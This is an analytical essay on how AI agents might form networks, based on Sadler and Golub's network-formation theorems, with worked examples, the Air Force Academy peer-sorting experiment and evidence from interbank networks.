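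The connections model fails the test. Consider the five-agent ring, with agents numbered 1 to 5 in order. When the ring is stable, agent 1 wants its link with agent 5 but not one with agent 4, while agent 3 wants its link with agent 4 but not one with agent 5. Agents 1 and 3 disagree about which of the two is the better partner because their positions in the network differ. The ring is neither nested nor made up of ordered overlapping cliques, so the theorem needs some condition of this kind.

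### Coders and translators

Agents can also disagree because they need different things. Suppose an online shop's agent needs software and a publisher's agent needs translations. Of two possible partners, one is good at coding and the other at translation. Their values to each agent, before the linking cost, are as follows.

| | Link with the coder | Link with the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent | 9 | 3 |
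| Publisher's agent | 3 | 9 |

If the linking cost is 5, the shop's agent wants only the coder and the publisher's agent wants only the translator. Consistency rules out this pattern, and no single score for capability would remove it. Hubs could still form, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they will or which agents would become hubs.

Specialization doesn't always cause this problem. The conflict arises only when the linking cost is between 3 and 9. At a cost of 2, both agents want both partners, and at 10, neither wants either. The conflict would also disappear if one candidate were better at both kinds of work. How often agents disagree in practice therefore depends partly on how much their skills vary together and on the linking cost.

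Sadler and Golub acknowledge that consistency and alignment are unlikely to hold across a whole network when subgroups rank partners differently. They suggest applying the conditions within a subgroup instead. For example, all coders might agree on which coders are better, and the theorem would then describe the links among coders. This result is of limited use for specialized agents, because a coder may gain much more from a translator than from another coder. The approach leaves out links between groups, which could be the ones that matter most.

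Another option is to treat each kind of work as a separate network. Sadler and Golub give the example of people who form ties both at work and through religious services. The work network consists of ordered cliques, the religious one is nested, and the two together have both central members and groups of similar people. Coding and translation links between AI agents could be separated in the same way, as long as having one kind of link doesn't make the other easier to form. That condition is doubtful if two agents only have to go through authentication and security checks once.

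Other models start from the differences between types. Darpö, Domínguez and Martín-Rodríguez (2020), in *Stable Research Networks with Bargaining and Heterogeneous Costs*, note that people with the same background usually work together more easily, but that this can change when a project needs complementary skills. *Formation of Networks in a Context with Diversity* (2023), by the same economists, models agents of two types who form links and then bargain. Links within a type are either cheaper or more expensive than links between types. Which networks are pairwise stable depends partly on how the types are arranged within each connected group. Both cases seem plausible for AI agents. Two agents built on the same software might connect more easily, while a coder and a translator might have more to offer each other.

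### Changing one thing at a time

Sadler and Golub's stability test lets an agent change its action level or a link, but not both at once. A program could easily do both in a single update. It could also anticipate how other agents will respond.

An earlier version of *Games on Endogenous Networks* defends the test with a "revision game". Time is continuous, and agents can change their action levels or links only when a random clock rings. Each agent has one clock for its action level and one for each other agent. When the clock for another agent rings, the agent can cut their link or, if they have none, propose one, which the other agent accepts or rejects immediately. All clocks ring at the same average rate, and agents value payoffs less the later they come.

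Sadler and Golub prove two results that hold when the clocks ring rarely enough, each agent has finitely many action levels, and there are no ties in payoffs. If agents who look ahead reach an outcome and stay there forever, that outcome is pairwise stable. Conversely, if they start at a pairwise stable outcome, there is an equilibrium in which they never leave it. Both results hold because the wait until the next change is so long that the immediate effect of a change outweighs anything that could follow.

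The requirement that clocks ring "rarely enough" can be very demanding. A network of n agents has n clocks for action levels and n(n − 1) for links, or n² in total. Suppose an agent gains 1 a day by cutting a link until the next ring of any clock, but in the worst case loses 1 a day from then on. Suppose also that it values a payoff 30 days away half as much as one today. It can then be sure that the cut is worthwhile only if the average wait until the next ring is more than 43 days. With ten agents there are 100 clocks, so each would have to ring less than about once every 12 years on average.

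That is a worst case, so agents might follow their immediate interests even if they could revise much more often. Still, software agents seem unlikely to meet the condition in general. On the Pilot Protocol, for instance, either agent can revoke trust at any time. The argument depends on how fast revisions are compared with how patient the agents are, so it works better for an agent that exists only for a one-hour job than for one that a company runs for years.

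The later version of the paper replaces the revision game with a simpler argument. The theorem holds for every pairwise stable outcome. If agents can make more kinds of change, such as changing links and actions together, some of these outcomes may no longer be stable, but the rest must still have one of the two shapes. This argument seems right to the extent that speed only gives agents more options.

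But speed can also deter agents from making changes. For example, the four-agent line from the previous section might last if B expected C to react within seconds, even though the line isn't pairwise stable. The theorem doesn't cover networks that last for this reason, so it is more reliable for agents that respond only to immediate payoffs, however fast they are, than for fast agents that look ahead.

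The order in which agents choose links and actions also matters. In some models, agents form the network first and then choose their action levels. Sadler and Golub argue that this assumes agents can commit to keeping or refusing links, which people forming friendships usually can't do. In 2021, the economist Bolletta claimed that agents in such a model would still sort themselves into overlapping cliques, but Golub reports that he, Hsieh and Sadler found a counterexample and an error in the analysis. AI agents whose owners sign year-long contracts would be closer to this two-stage model, because their links would already be fixed when they decide how much to do. For them, positive spillovers and action–link substitutes may not be enough to predict sorting.

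## When the most capable agents become hubs

With positive spillovers and action–link complements, the most active agents have the most links. If more capable agents are also more active, any hubs that form will be the most capable agents. This argument has four premises.

1. A link exists only if both agents want it.
2. Agents with higher action levels are more desirable partners. Anyone who wants a link with one agent also wants a link with any more active agent.
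3. Agents with higher action levels also want more links. They want every partner that a less active agent wants.
4. Everyone agrees on who ranks above whom, so a single ranking covers both desirability and appetite for links.

It follows that the stable network is nested, as *Games on Endogenous Networks* proves. Suppose agent j ranks above agent i, and let k be any partner of i other than j. Since i and k are linked, both want that link. Agent k wants a link with i, so by the second premise it also wants one with j. Agent i wants a link with k, so by the third premise j does too. A stable network has no missing link that both sides want, so j and k are linked. Therefore j is linked to all of i's other partners and has at least as many links as i.

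Without the third premise, j could refuse k, and the proof would fail.

### What counts as nested

The exact definition of a nested network also covers agents with equally many links. Whenever agent j has at least as many links as agent i, every partner of i must be either j itself or a partner of j. Two agents with equally many links must therefore have the same partners, apart from each other. A network of two separate pairs, A–B and C–D, is not nested, because A and C have one link each but A's partner is B and C's partner is D.

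The star, the complete network and the empty network all pass. In a star, every outer agent's only partner is the center. In the complete network everyone has the same partners, and in the empty network no agent has any partners to compare.

One can build any nested network by adding agents one at a time and linking each newcomer either to everyone already there or to no one. For six agents, this gives 32 of the 156 possible network shapes. So the theorem rules out about four-fifths of the shapes, but the remaining fifth includes both the most and the least centralized.

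Every nested network has a core of agents who are all linked to each other and a periphery of agents whose links, if any, are all to the core. A peripheral agent's partners are a subset of the partners of any peripheral agent with more links. Any two agents with links are at most two steps apart, because they can reach each other through the best-connected agent.

Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Nestedness in complex networks*, review another way to describe the same networks. A network is nested exactly when one can give each agent a single score such that two agents are linked if their scores add up to more than some threshold, and not linked otherwise. That score could just as well be size, age or reputation as capability, so finding that a network is nested doesn't show that its hubs are the most capable agents.

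### Ties, unequal costs and limited capacity

The proof assumes that no agent is indifferent about a link. Suppose four agents all have action level 2, and a link is worth the product of the two agents' levels minus a linking cost of 4. Every link is then worth zero to both agents. No agent gains by cutting or adding a link, so all 64 possible networks pass Jackson and Wolinsky's test, including the two separate pairs. All 64 fail Sadler and Golub's stricter test, because every link would only break even.

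Exact ties are a coincidence, so this assumption doesn't seem very restrictive. Near-ties could be more of a problem in practice, because an agent that can't judge value precisely may treat a link worth slightly more than nothing as worthless.

Unequal linking costs are a more serious problem. Sadler and Golub remark that the result still holds if each agent has its own linking cost, as long as the benefit of a link rises with both agents' levels. This appears to need a further restriction. Suppose four agents have levels 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a link is worth the product of the two levels minus the agent's own linking cost, which is 11 for agents 4 and 3, and 1 for agents 2 and 1. Agents 4 and 3 link because their product, 12, exceeds 11, and agents 2 and 1 link because their product, 2, exceeds 1. Agent 2 would also like to link with agent 4, but their product is 8, which is less than agent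 4's cost. The result is two separate pairs, which isn't a nested network.

The theorem can fail when linking costs differ between agents, because the most active agents may no longer want the most links. It still holds if the differences are too small to have this effect. For AI agents, the question is whether linking costs rise with capability. They could, if an hour that a very capable agent spends on a partner takes it away from more valuable work.

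Limited capacity can have a similar effect. *Games on Endogenous Networks* notes that nested networks may be impossible if each further link costs more than the last, because some agents in a nested network need many links. In an extreme case, each agent can keep only two links. Suppose there are six agents with levels 1 to 6, and a linking cost of 1 makes every link worth having. If agents can swap partners, 6, 5 and 4 link to each other, which leaves 3, 2 and 1 to link among themselves.

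### How concentrated the links are

A stable network can be nested and still have no hubs. Suppose the same six agents have no limit on their links. Each agent's level is fixed, so it can be read as the agent's capability. A link is worth the product of the two agents' levels minus the linking cost c, so two agents link if that product is greater than c. A link might have this value if the agents pool their data and each agent's data makes the other's more useful.

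| Linking cost c | Number of links | Degrees, from agent 6 down to agent 1 | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 11 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 7 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 4 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

All six networks are nested, and no agent ever has more links than a more capable one. At c = 17, agents 6, 5 and 4 form the core, agent 3 is linked only to agent 6, and agents 2 and 1 have no links. The rank correlation between degree and capability is 0.97. The average capability gap across links is 1.75, below the benchmark of 2.3 for all pairs, because most of the links are inside the core and the weakest agents have none. Someone who measured only the gap could mistake this network for a mildly stratified one.

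Centralization never goes above 0.5 in this example, whatever the linking cost. It is low when linking costs are very high, because hardly any agents have links, and when they are very low, because all agents have them. So a common standard that lowers the linking cost could make an agent network more concentrated or less, depending on how high the cost was before.

Now suppose the levels are 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the linking cost is 5. The strongest agent's links each have a product of 10, so they all form. Links between the others each have a product of 1, so none do. The network is a star, with a centralization of 1. The hub gains 5 from each of its links, or 25 in total, and each of the others gains 5.

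More generally, a star forms in this model if the linking cost is below the product of the highest and lowest levels but above the product of the second- and third-highest. With levels 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, any cost between 1 and 10 works. With levels 1 to 6, the cost would have to be below 6 and above 20, which is impossible. A star is therefore possible only if the ratio of the highest level to the second-highest is greater than the ratio of the third-highest to the lowest. The best agent needs only a small lead if the others are nearly equal, but a large one if they differ widely.

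Progress can raise or lower centralization, depending on which agents improve. At c = 17, the network has 4 links and a centralization of 0.5. If only agent 6 doubles its level, it gains a link with agent 2 and centralization rises to 0.7. If all six agents double their levels, the network has 12 links and centralization falls to 0.3. In this example, improving every agent has the same effect as lowering the link cost.

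The exact numbers depend on the product formula, which also makes a link equally valuable to both agents. This helps the weaker agent, because the stronger one wants a link whenever the weaker one does.

### The smallest and largest stable networks

When agents choose their action levels, it's less obvious that a stable network exists. Sadler and Golub prove that one does if action levels are strategic complements and a worthwhile link stays worthwhile when other links are added.

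Agents can reach a stable network by starting with no links and the lowest possible action levels. They add any links that both sides want, raise their levels in response, and repeat. Links and higher levels make each other more attractive, so no agent wants to undo an earlier step, and the process eventually settles. It ends at the smallest stable network, whose links all appear in every other stable network. If agents instead start with the complete network and the highest possible levels, then cut back, they reach the largest stable network.

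The two can be very different. Suppose three agents have abilities of 10, 2 and 2. As before, the private part of an agent's payoff is its ability times its action level, minus half the square of that level. A link adds a tenth of the product of the two agents' levels, minus a linking cost of 1.

Without links, the agents choose levels of 10, 2 and 2. A link between the strongest agent and a weaker one is worth 1 to each, while a link between the two weaker agents is worth −0.6, so a star forms around the strongest agent. All three then raise their levels, but a link between the weaker two is still not quite worthwhile. But if all three start linked, the weaker two have higher levels, and their link is worth keeping.

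| | Star | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Action level of the strongest agent | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Action level of each weaker agent | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Value of a link between the weaker agents | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Payoff of the strongest agent | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| Payoff of each weaker agent | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Centralization | 1 | 0 |

The star and the complete network are both stable and nested under the same abilities and linking cost, but the star has the highest possible centralization and the complete network has the lowest. All three agents would be better off in the complete network. Starting from the star, the two weaker agents don't link to each other because each judges the link at their current action levels, before either has responded to it. Agents that start as strangers would therefore end up with a hub, while agents introduced to each other by a common owner might avoid one.

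In this example, links also narrow the gap between the agents, so having a hub doesn't necessarily widen the strongest agent's lead. In the star, the weaker agents raise their levels by about half, from 2 to 3.1, while the strongest raises its level by only 6%.

The existence result uses the ordinary version of pairwise stability, which allows indifference, but the theorem about nested networks uses the strict version. If some agents are indifferent, a stable network must exist but might not be nested.

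### People in the same situation

Horvath (2024), in *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, ran an online experiment with a game much like the three-agent example. People in groups of five or nine played 30 rounds. In each round they chose how much effort to put in and whom to link to, and they benefited from their partners' effort. Unlike in the theory, one person could create a link alone by paying for it, so the experiment doesn't test the first premise.

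When links were cheap, the complete network was the only equilibrium. When they were expensive, the star and the empty network were also equilibria. Over the last ten rounds, groups of nine never formed an equilibrium network. Groups of five formed the complete network about 25% of the time when links were cheap and 19% of the time when they were expensive. Allowing for mistakes raises these figures to 77% and 67%. Depending on the version of the game, people formed about 60% to 80% of all possible links, although most of the missing links would have been profitable.

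People linked to those who made the most effort in the group and passed over those who ranked low, even when a link to them was worth more than it cost. Horvath then showed people exactly what each link was worth, but they didn't form significantly more links.

People seem to agree that more active partners are better, as the second premise requires. But they choose the most active ones instead of asking whether each link is worth its cost. In the groups of nine, the best-connected person had about four more links than the worst-connected, even though everyone had the same payoff function. If AI agents choose partners the same way, their links will be more concentrated than the theory predicts.

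### Banks and trading countries

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from finance and trade. König, Tessone and Zenou (2012), in *Nestedness in Networks*, measured nestedness in four such networks. In a table of who is linked to whom, with rows and columns sorted by how well connected each member is, a perfectly nested network has all its links in one corner, with a clean boundary. A network's "temperature" measures how far it departs from this pattern, with 0 for a perfect match.

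| Network | Members | Temperature | Average distance between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian banks, 2008 | 770 | 0.05 | 2.27 |
| Cross-border banking, 2011 | 239 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| Arms trade, 1950–2010 | 246 | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| Trade between countries, 2000 | 196 | 7.26 | 2.25 |

König and colleagues compared each of the four networks with 500 random ones and found that so much nestedness was extremely unlikely to arise by chance. They caution that temperatures are hard to compare between networks of different size and density, so the ranking in the table is only rough.

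These features don't make the networks perfectly nested. In a perfectly nested network, any two members that have links are at most two steps apart, so the average distance must be below 2. It is above 2 in three of the four networks, including the Austrian banks with their very low temperature. The American payment network Fedwire has the same general shape. On an average day it connected just over 5,000 banks. They had 15 partners on average, but a few hubs had thousands. Even so, some banks were about six steps apart. Mariani and colleagues conclude that perfectly nested networks are rarely, if ever, found in the real world.

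Later studies of banks mostly find the same broad pattern, with a small core and a large periphery. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026), a model of the eurozone's banks, finds it in most of the types of link it covers. *Stylized facts in money markets* (2024) finds that only 10% to 20% of possible pairs among the eurozone's 47 largest banks were linked by loans secured by collateral. But 80% to 100% of the network stayed the same from one period to the next, so these are standing relations, much like the links in the theory.

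*Reciprocity in Interbank Markets* (2024) is harder to reconcile with a nested network. Its data contain slightly more links within the periphery than within the core, whereas a perfectly nested network would have none within the periphery. The core looks more important when measured by money instead of links. Banks in the core lend each other €104.3 billion in total, compared with €46.6 billion among banks in the periphery, and more than 2.5 times as much per relationship. The theory treats a link as either present or absent, so it can't capture this difference.

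Researchers also dispute what nestedness adds to the fact that some members have many more links than others. Bruno, Saracco and colleagues (2020), in *The ambiguity of nestedness under soft and hard constraints*, point out that random networks in which each member keeps its number of links are typically as nested as real ones. In tests on 40 networks of plants and pollinators, they found that whether a real network is more nested than random ones can depend on how nestedness is measured and how strictly the numbers of links are held fixed.

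This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because the number of links each agent has (its degree) completely determines a perfectly nested network. For example, the six-agent network at c = 17 has degrees of 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The agent with three links must be linked to the only other three agents that have any, and the remaining link must be between the two agents with degree 2. A shuffle that preserves everyone's degree can only return the same network, so a test based on such shuffles would find nothing unusual in a network that fits the theory perfectly. But nestedness also adds little evidence for the theory once we know how unequal the degrees are, since any other process that leads to very unequal degrees could produce a similar pattern.

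The bigger gap is that these studies don't measure capability. They sort members by how well connected they are, so they can show that a network has a core but not that the most capable members are in it. Mariani and colleagues describe a more suitable test, which sorts members by some other property and checks whether the network is still nested. For AI agents, that property could be a score on a set of tasks. In finance and trade, the closest substitute for capability is usually size. Large banks and countries do tend to have more partners, but size is not the same as capability.

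König and colleagues suggest that large banks may also accept small ones because they can charge them more in return for the security and lower costs that small banks gain from the relationship. The theorem doesn't include this reason.

Co-authorship also needs both sides' consent, but according to König and colleagues, co-authorship networks tend not to be nested, and researchers with many co-authors tend to work with others who also have many. One possible reason is limited capacity. In an extension of their model, agents can keep only so many links and search at random when a preferred partner refuses. Well-connected agents can then end up linked mainly to each other.

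## When agents sort into groups of similar capability

Capable agents become hubs only if they want links as much as others want links with them. Suppose instead that an agent with a higher action level is still a more desirable partner but finds links less worthwhile. This happens when each agent sets how much compute it spends on every partner's requests. The third premise of the previous section is then reversed, so an agent wants every partner that a more active agent wants, and perhaps others that the more active agent would refuse.

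### Why agents in between must be linked

*Games on Endogenous Networks* proves that, under these conditions, if two agents are linked, then everyone ranked between them is linked to both. The proof starts with three agents, i, j and k, ranked from highest to lowest, where i and k are linked. Agent i therefore wants the link with k.

1. Agent i wants a link with j, because j is more desirable than k.
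2. Agent k wants a link with j, because i does and k is less selective than i.
3. Agent j wants a link with k, because i does and j is less selective than i.
4. Agent j wants a link with i, because it wants one with k and i is more desirable than k.

Both sides therefore want the links i–j and j–k, and a stable network must contain them.

The same argument applies to any two agents ranked between i and k, so everyone from i down to k forms a clique. The network therefore consists of ordered overlapping cliques.

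The proof uses only the fact that i wants k. When the value of a link depends only on the two agents' levels, the weaker agent accepts whenever the stronger one does, so the stronger agent effectively decides whether the link forms.

The theorem's first consequence for hubs is that the top-ranked agent can never have more links than the agent just below it. If the top agent has any links, the second agent ranks between it and its other partners, so the second agent is linked to the top agent and all of those partners.

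Second, a hub can't be the only agent with many links. In a star with three or more outer agents, at least two of them rank on the same side of the center. By the theorem those two must be linked, so the network can't be a star. An agent with 50 partners has at least 25 on one side of it in the ranking. Those 25 form a clique with it, so each of them has at least 25 links.

### An example with six agents

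Suppose six agents have fixed levels from 1 to 6, which we can read as their capabilities. To an agent, a link is worth the partner's level minus 0.55 times the agent's own level. The subtracted amount might represent time taken from the agent's own work, which is worth more if the agent is more capable.

Agent 6 gains 1.7 from a link with agent 5 and 0.7 from one with agent 4, but would lose 0.3 from a link with agent 3, so it refuses that link. Agent 3 would gain 4.35 from the link, more than enough to compensate agent 6, but this example doesn't allow payments. Repeating this process down the ranking gives the cliques {6, 5, 4}, {5, 4, 3} and {3, 2}, with agent 1 on its own.

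From agent 6 down to agent 1, the agents have 2, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 links. Centralization is 0.3, and the average capability gap is 1.3 across links, compared with 2.3 across all pairs. Agent 6, the most capable, has fewer links than the three agents below it and gains only 2.4 in total from its links, while agent 4 gains 7.4.

The rank correlation between degree and capability is still 0.58, because the two weakest agents have the fewest links. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that the hubs are the most capable agents, since it may only show that the least capable agents are left out.

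The number of links depends on how much weight an agent's own level has in the cost.

| Weight on own level | Number of links | Degrees, from agent 6 down to agent 1 | Average gap across links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 6 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |

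At a weight of 0.3, agents 3 and 2 have the most links. They are close enough to agent 6 for it to accept them, and they also accept agent 1, which agent 6 does not.

An agent's degree also depends on how many others are near its level. If the levels were 6, 5.8, 5.6, 5.4, 2 and 1, with a weight of 0.55, the top four would all link to each other and the bottom two would have no links. The most capable agents would be the best connected, but only because there are many of them at similar levels. A network of AI agents might look like this if many of them ran on the same few leading models.

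### The Air Force Academy experiment

The best-known evidence that people sort this way comes from an attempt to help weak students. For years, the US Air Force Academy randomly assigned first-year cadets to squadrons of about 30, who lived, ate and studied together. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) used the records of six graduating classes to estimate how cadets affect each other's grades. Weaker cadets did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. Their grade point average was about 0.05 higher when the share of such peers was ten percentage points higher.

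The academy then let the researchers test this on the cadets who entered in 2007 and 2008. They assigned half to squadrons at random and sorted the other half with an algorithm meant to give the weakest third as many peers with high verbal scores as possible. In the sorted half, these peers made up 38% of a weak cadet's squadron on average, compared with 28% in the earlier classes. The algorithm did this by putting weak and strong cadets together and moving many of those in the middle into squadrons of their own.

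| Cadets, by predicted grades | Expected effect on grade point average | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The bottom third lost about as much as it was expected to gain. On its own, this loss is borderline evidence of harm (p = 0.055), but it is strong evidence against the prediction. Only one of 1,000 simulations that assumed the predicted effect produced a statistically significant loss.

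Carrell and colleagues asked the cadets afterward who they had studied with. Among weak cadets, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. Of this difference, 12.5 points would be expected even if cadets had picked partners at random from their squadrons, because the designed squadrons contained more weak cadets. The other 4.6 points reflect a change in whom cadets chose. Strong cadets in the designed squadrons also avoided weak ones more than strong cadets elsewhere.

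Only about a quarter of the cadets gave usable answers, and they were recalling their first year one or two years later. But partial roommate records support the same conclusion. Weak cadets in the designed squadrons were 9.5 percentage points less likely to choose a strong roommate, and the mix of cadets available explains only 4.7 points of that.

### A model with five cadets

Sadler and Golub explain the result with a model in which each cadet has an ability bᵢ and chooses a level of study sᵢ. The private part of the payoff is bᵢsᵢ − ½sᵢ², as before. A link with cadet j adds

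αsᵢsⱼ − ½sᵢ²,

where α is the strength of the spillovers. Studying more makes a cadet a better partner but raises the cost of each link.

With α = 1, a cadet wants a link whenever the partner's level is more than half its own. This is the same rule as in the six-agent example, with 0.5 in place of 0.55, but levels can now change. A cadet's best level is the average of its own ability and its partners' levels, so linking brings partners' levels closer together.

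*Games on Endogenous Networks* compares three squadrons of five cadets. Each squadron after the first replaces one middle-ability cadet from the previous squadron with a strong one. The payoffs in the table follow from the formula.

| Abilities | Network | Level of weak cadets | Level of strong cadets | Payoff of each weak cadet | Payoff of each strong cadet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Complete | 5.5 | 6.3 | 76 | 100 |
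| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Complete | 6 | 6.8 | 90 | 117 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, starting as strangers | Two cliques | 4 | 9 | 16 | 122 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, starting fully linked | Complete | 6.5 | 7.3 | 106 | 134 |

The first replacement helps the weak cadets, as one would expect from the academy's old records. The second removes the last middle cadet. If the cadets start as strangers, the squadron then splits into a weak pair and a strong trio. The weak cadets lose their strong partners and study less, and their level drops from 6 to 4.

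A single middle cadet makes this difference by changing how much the others study. If nobody is linked yet, a strong cadet at level 9 wants partners above 4.5 and refuses a weak cadet at level 4. But the middle cadet, at level 6, accepts anyone above 3. Once the weak and middle cadets link, the middle cadet's level falls to 5.3 and the weak cadet's rises to about 4.7, which is high enough for the strong cadet to accept.

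If levels were fixed, the middle cadet wouldn't affect whether strong and weak cadets link. In the six-agent example, adding an agent at level 4.5 wouldn't make agent 6 accept agent 3. For AI agents, the effect of adding agents of middling capability therefore depends on whether a partner can change what an agent delivers, for instance by giving it better data. If it can't, middling agents may link to both the strongest and the weakest agents, but they won't lead those agents to link to each other.

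### Where the cadets start

The third squadron has two stable networks, so its members' abilities alone don't determine whether it splits. If all five cadets are linked from the start, the strong ones have a level of 7.3 and the weak ones 6.5, which is close enough for everyone to keep every link. Everyone is better off than in the split network, including the strong cadets, who study less but have more partners. Cadets who arrive as strangers and form one link at a time never form this network, because the first link between a strong and a weak cadet would leave the strong one worse off by 4.5.

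More than one network can be stable over a wide range of abilities. Suppose α is 0.9 and four cadets have equal ability, while a fifth is stronger. If the fifth has between about 1.4 and 7.9 times the ability of the others, the complete network is stable, but so is one in which the other four form a clique and the fifth has no links. As before, a common owner could get the better network by linking all the agents at the start.

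### How well the model fits

The model explains why a small change in a squadron's makeup can help weak cadets while a larger one hurts them. It fits the results for the strong cadets less well. In the model, their level rises from 6.8 to 9 when the squadron splits, which is more than the weak cadets lose, but in the experiment the grades of the top third barely changed.

Some of the earlier, randomly assigned squadrons also had few middle cadets, and weak cadets did no worse there. In squadrons with fewer than six middle cadets, weak cadets' grades were 0.07 higher than usual, although this could be chance. The model can account for this only if those squadrons still had enough middle cadets to hold them together and the designed squadrons didn't. In the model, one in five is enough, or six in a squadron of 30.

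It's also unclear who refused whom. In the model, weak cadets want strong partners and the strong ones refuse. Carrell and colleagues suggest that cadets were drawn to others like themselves, in which case the weak cadets may have preferred each other. They also can't rule out that middle cadets help weak ones directly, in which case removing the middle cadets would harm the weak ones even if nobody changed partners. A survey of who studied together can't separate these explanations. It might be easier with AI agents, because a log of requests and rejections would show which side refused.

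### When benefits don't add up

The theorem requires the value of each link to be independent of an agent's other links. *On the Difficulty of Characterizing Network Formation with Endogenous Behavior* (Golub, Hsieh and Sadler, 2023) shows what can go wrong when agents respond to the average of their partners instead, using a counterexample to Bolletta's claim about sorting. In this example, the strongest of three agents is linked to the other two, but the middle agent refuses to link to the weakest.

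A simplified version with fixed levels of 10, 5 and 4 shows why. Suppose an agent's benefit is its own level times the average level of its partners, plus 10 for each link. Agent 10 is already linked to agent 5. If it adds agent 4, its partners' average falls from 5 to 4.5. This lowers its benefit by 5, but the new link adds 10, so it gains 5. Agent 5 has only agent 10 as a partner. If it adds agent 4, its partners' average falls from 10 to 7. This lowers its benefit by 15 and the new link adds only 10, so it refuses. The result is a small star around the most capable agent.

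Averaging could matter for AI agents too. If an agent takes the mean of its partners' forecasts, a weak partner hurts it more when its other partners are strong. The theorem better fits an agent that gives each partner a separate task, because the harm from a weak partner then doesn't depend on how strong the others are.

Golub and colleagues also show that a more capable agent isn't always a more desirable partner. In another example, an outsider would rather link with an agent whose effort is 14 than with a more capable agent whose effort is 11, because the first agent's partners have raised its effort. Cliques ordered by effort therefore needn't be ordered by capability.

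### Sorting among equals

Agents can sort into groups even when they are all equally capable. *Games on Endogenous Networks* gives an example about status that combines negative spillovers with action–link complements. Each person gains 1 from every friend but loses δ for each unit by which that friend outspends them. People can avoid this loss by matching their friends' spending, so a clique of k people can sustain spending up to (k − 1)δ above what each would choose alone.

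Suppose seven identical people have a δ of 0.6. They can split into a group of five, who each spend 2.4 extra, and a pair, who each spend 0.6 extra. A friendship across the groups would cause the lower spender 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 in envy, more than its benefit of 1, so the lower spender refuses. If δ were below about 0.45, all seven would always stay together.

Members of the two groups are equally capable but behave differently. Evidence that AI agents sort by how much compute they use or how many tasks they finish would not, on its own, show that they sort by capability.

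### When the network never settles

All these predictions assume that the network settles. It may not settle under positive spillovers and action–link substitutes. In Sadler and Golub's example, two agents link while active, go idle once linked, cut the link and start again. Two agents that share search results could do the same if each stopped updating its own index once it had access to the other's.

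A stable sorted network exists if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions. First, agents must fall into natural groups. At the capability levels they would choose alone, all agents within a group want to link with each other, and at least one of the two agents refuses any link between groups. Second, links must pull agents toward their partners, so that an agent's best level lies between the level it would choose alone and the levels of its partners.

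The weak and strong cadets in the third squadron meet both conditions. The two agents in the cycle fail the second condition, because each would be active alone and has an active partner, yet its best choice is to be idle. So sorting is a safer prediction when partners bring out similar effort in each other than when they free-ride.

### Two kinds of link at once

Overlaying a sorted network on a nested one, as in Sadler and Golub's example of work and religious services, can hide both patterns.

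For example, suppose six agents with capabilities 1 to 6 help each other with compute and pool data. The compute links form two cliques, {6, 5, 4} and {3, 2, 1}. Agent 6 has far more data than the others, so the data links form a star around it. Two pairs, 6–5 and 6–4, have both kinds of link, so nine pairs are linked.

| Links counted | Centralization | Rank correlation of degree and capability | Average gap across links |
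|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0 | undefined | 1.3 |
| Data only | 1 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 |

The combined network consists of two overlapping cliques, {6, 5, 4} and {6, 3, 2, 1}, and isn't nested. The cliques don't follow the order of capability, because agent 3 is linked to agent 6 but not to agent 5, which ranks between them. The network's rank correlation is zero even though its hub is the most capable agent, because agents 3, 2 and 1 have three partners each while agents 5 and 4 have only two. Its average gap is close to the benchmark of 2.3, so this measure doesn't reveal the sorting in the compute links. Someone who recorded only whether two agents work together could conclude that capability plays no part in who links with whom. They would have to record what each link is for to see the two patterns.

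## What a capable agent gains from a weaker partner

Whether capable agents become hubs or sort depends on how much they want weaker partners, and so on what a link costs them.

Suppose an hour of running time earns a strong agent 10 and a weak agent 1. A third agent offers each of them a one-hour job that pays 5. If neither can do two things at once, the weak agent accepts and the strong one refuses, because it would give up 10 to earn 5. But if each can start a second copy of itself for 2, both accept. A capable agent that accepts a link may therefore give up the value of the work it puts aside, or only the price of more compute.

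### Which costs rise with capability

Whether a network favors hubs or sorting depends on whether a link becomes more or less worthwhile to an agent as its own capability rises. Reducing the effort of linking equally for every agent adds links, but it doesn't favor hubs over sorting. Several features of AI agents could make a link's value change with the agent's capability.

| Feature | Why capability matters | Condition it supports |
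|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | A strong agent can help others without putting valuable work aside | Removes a reason for substitutes |
| Reusable results | A strong agent has more to share, and can send the same result many times | Complements, if partners give something back |
| Data from partners | A strong agent may get more out of the same data | Complements |
| Fixed compute budget | Time spent on partners displaces more valuable work | Substitutes |
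| Long conversations | A larger model usually costs more to run per word | Substitutes |
| Checking a partner's work | A strong agent catches more errors, but its time is worth more | Either |
| Security exposure | A strong agent often has access to more systems | Substitutes |

It is less clear whether a capable agent gains reputation from a weaker partner. The agent may earn better reviews, but if it already has a long record, one more satisfied partner adds little.

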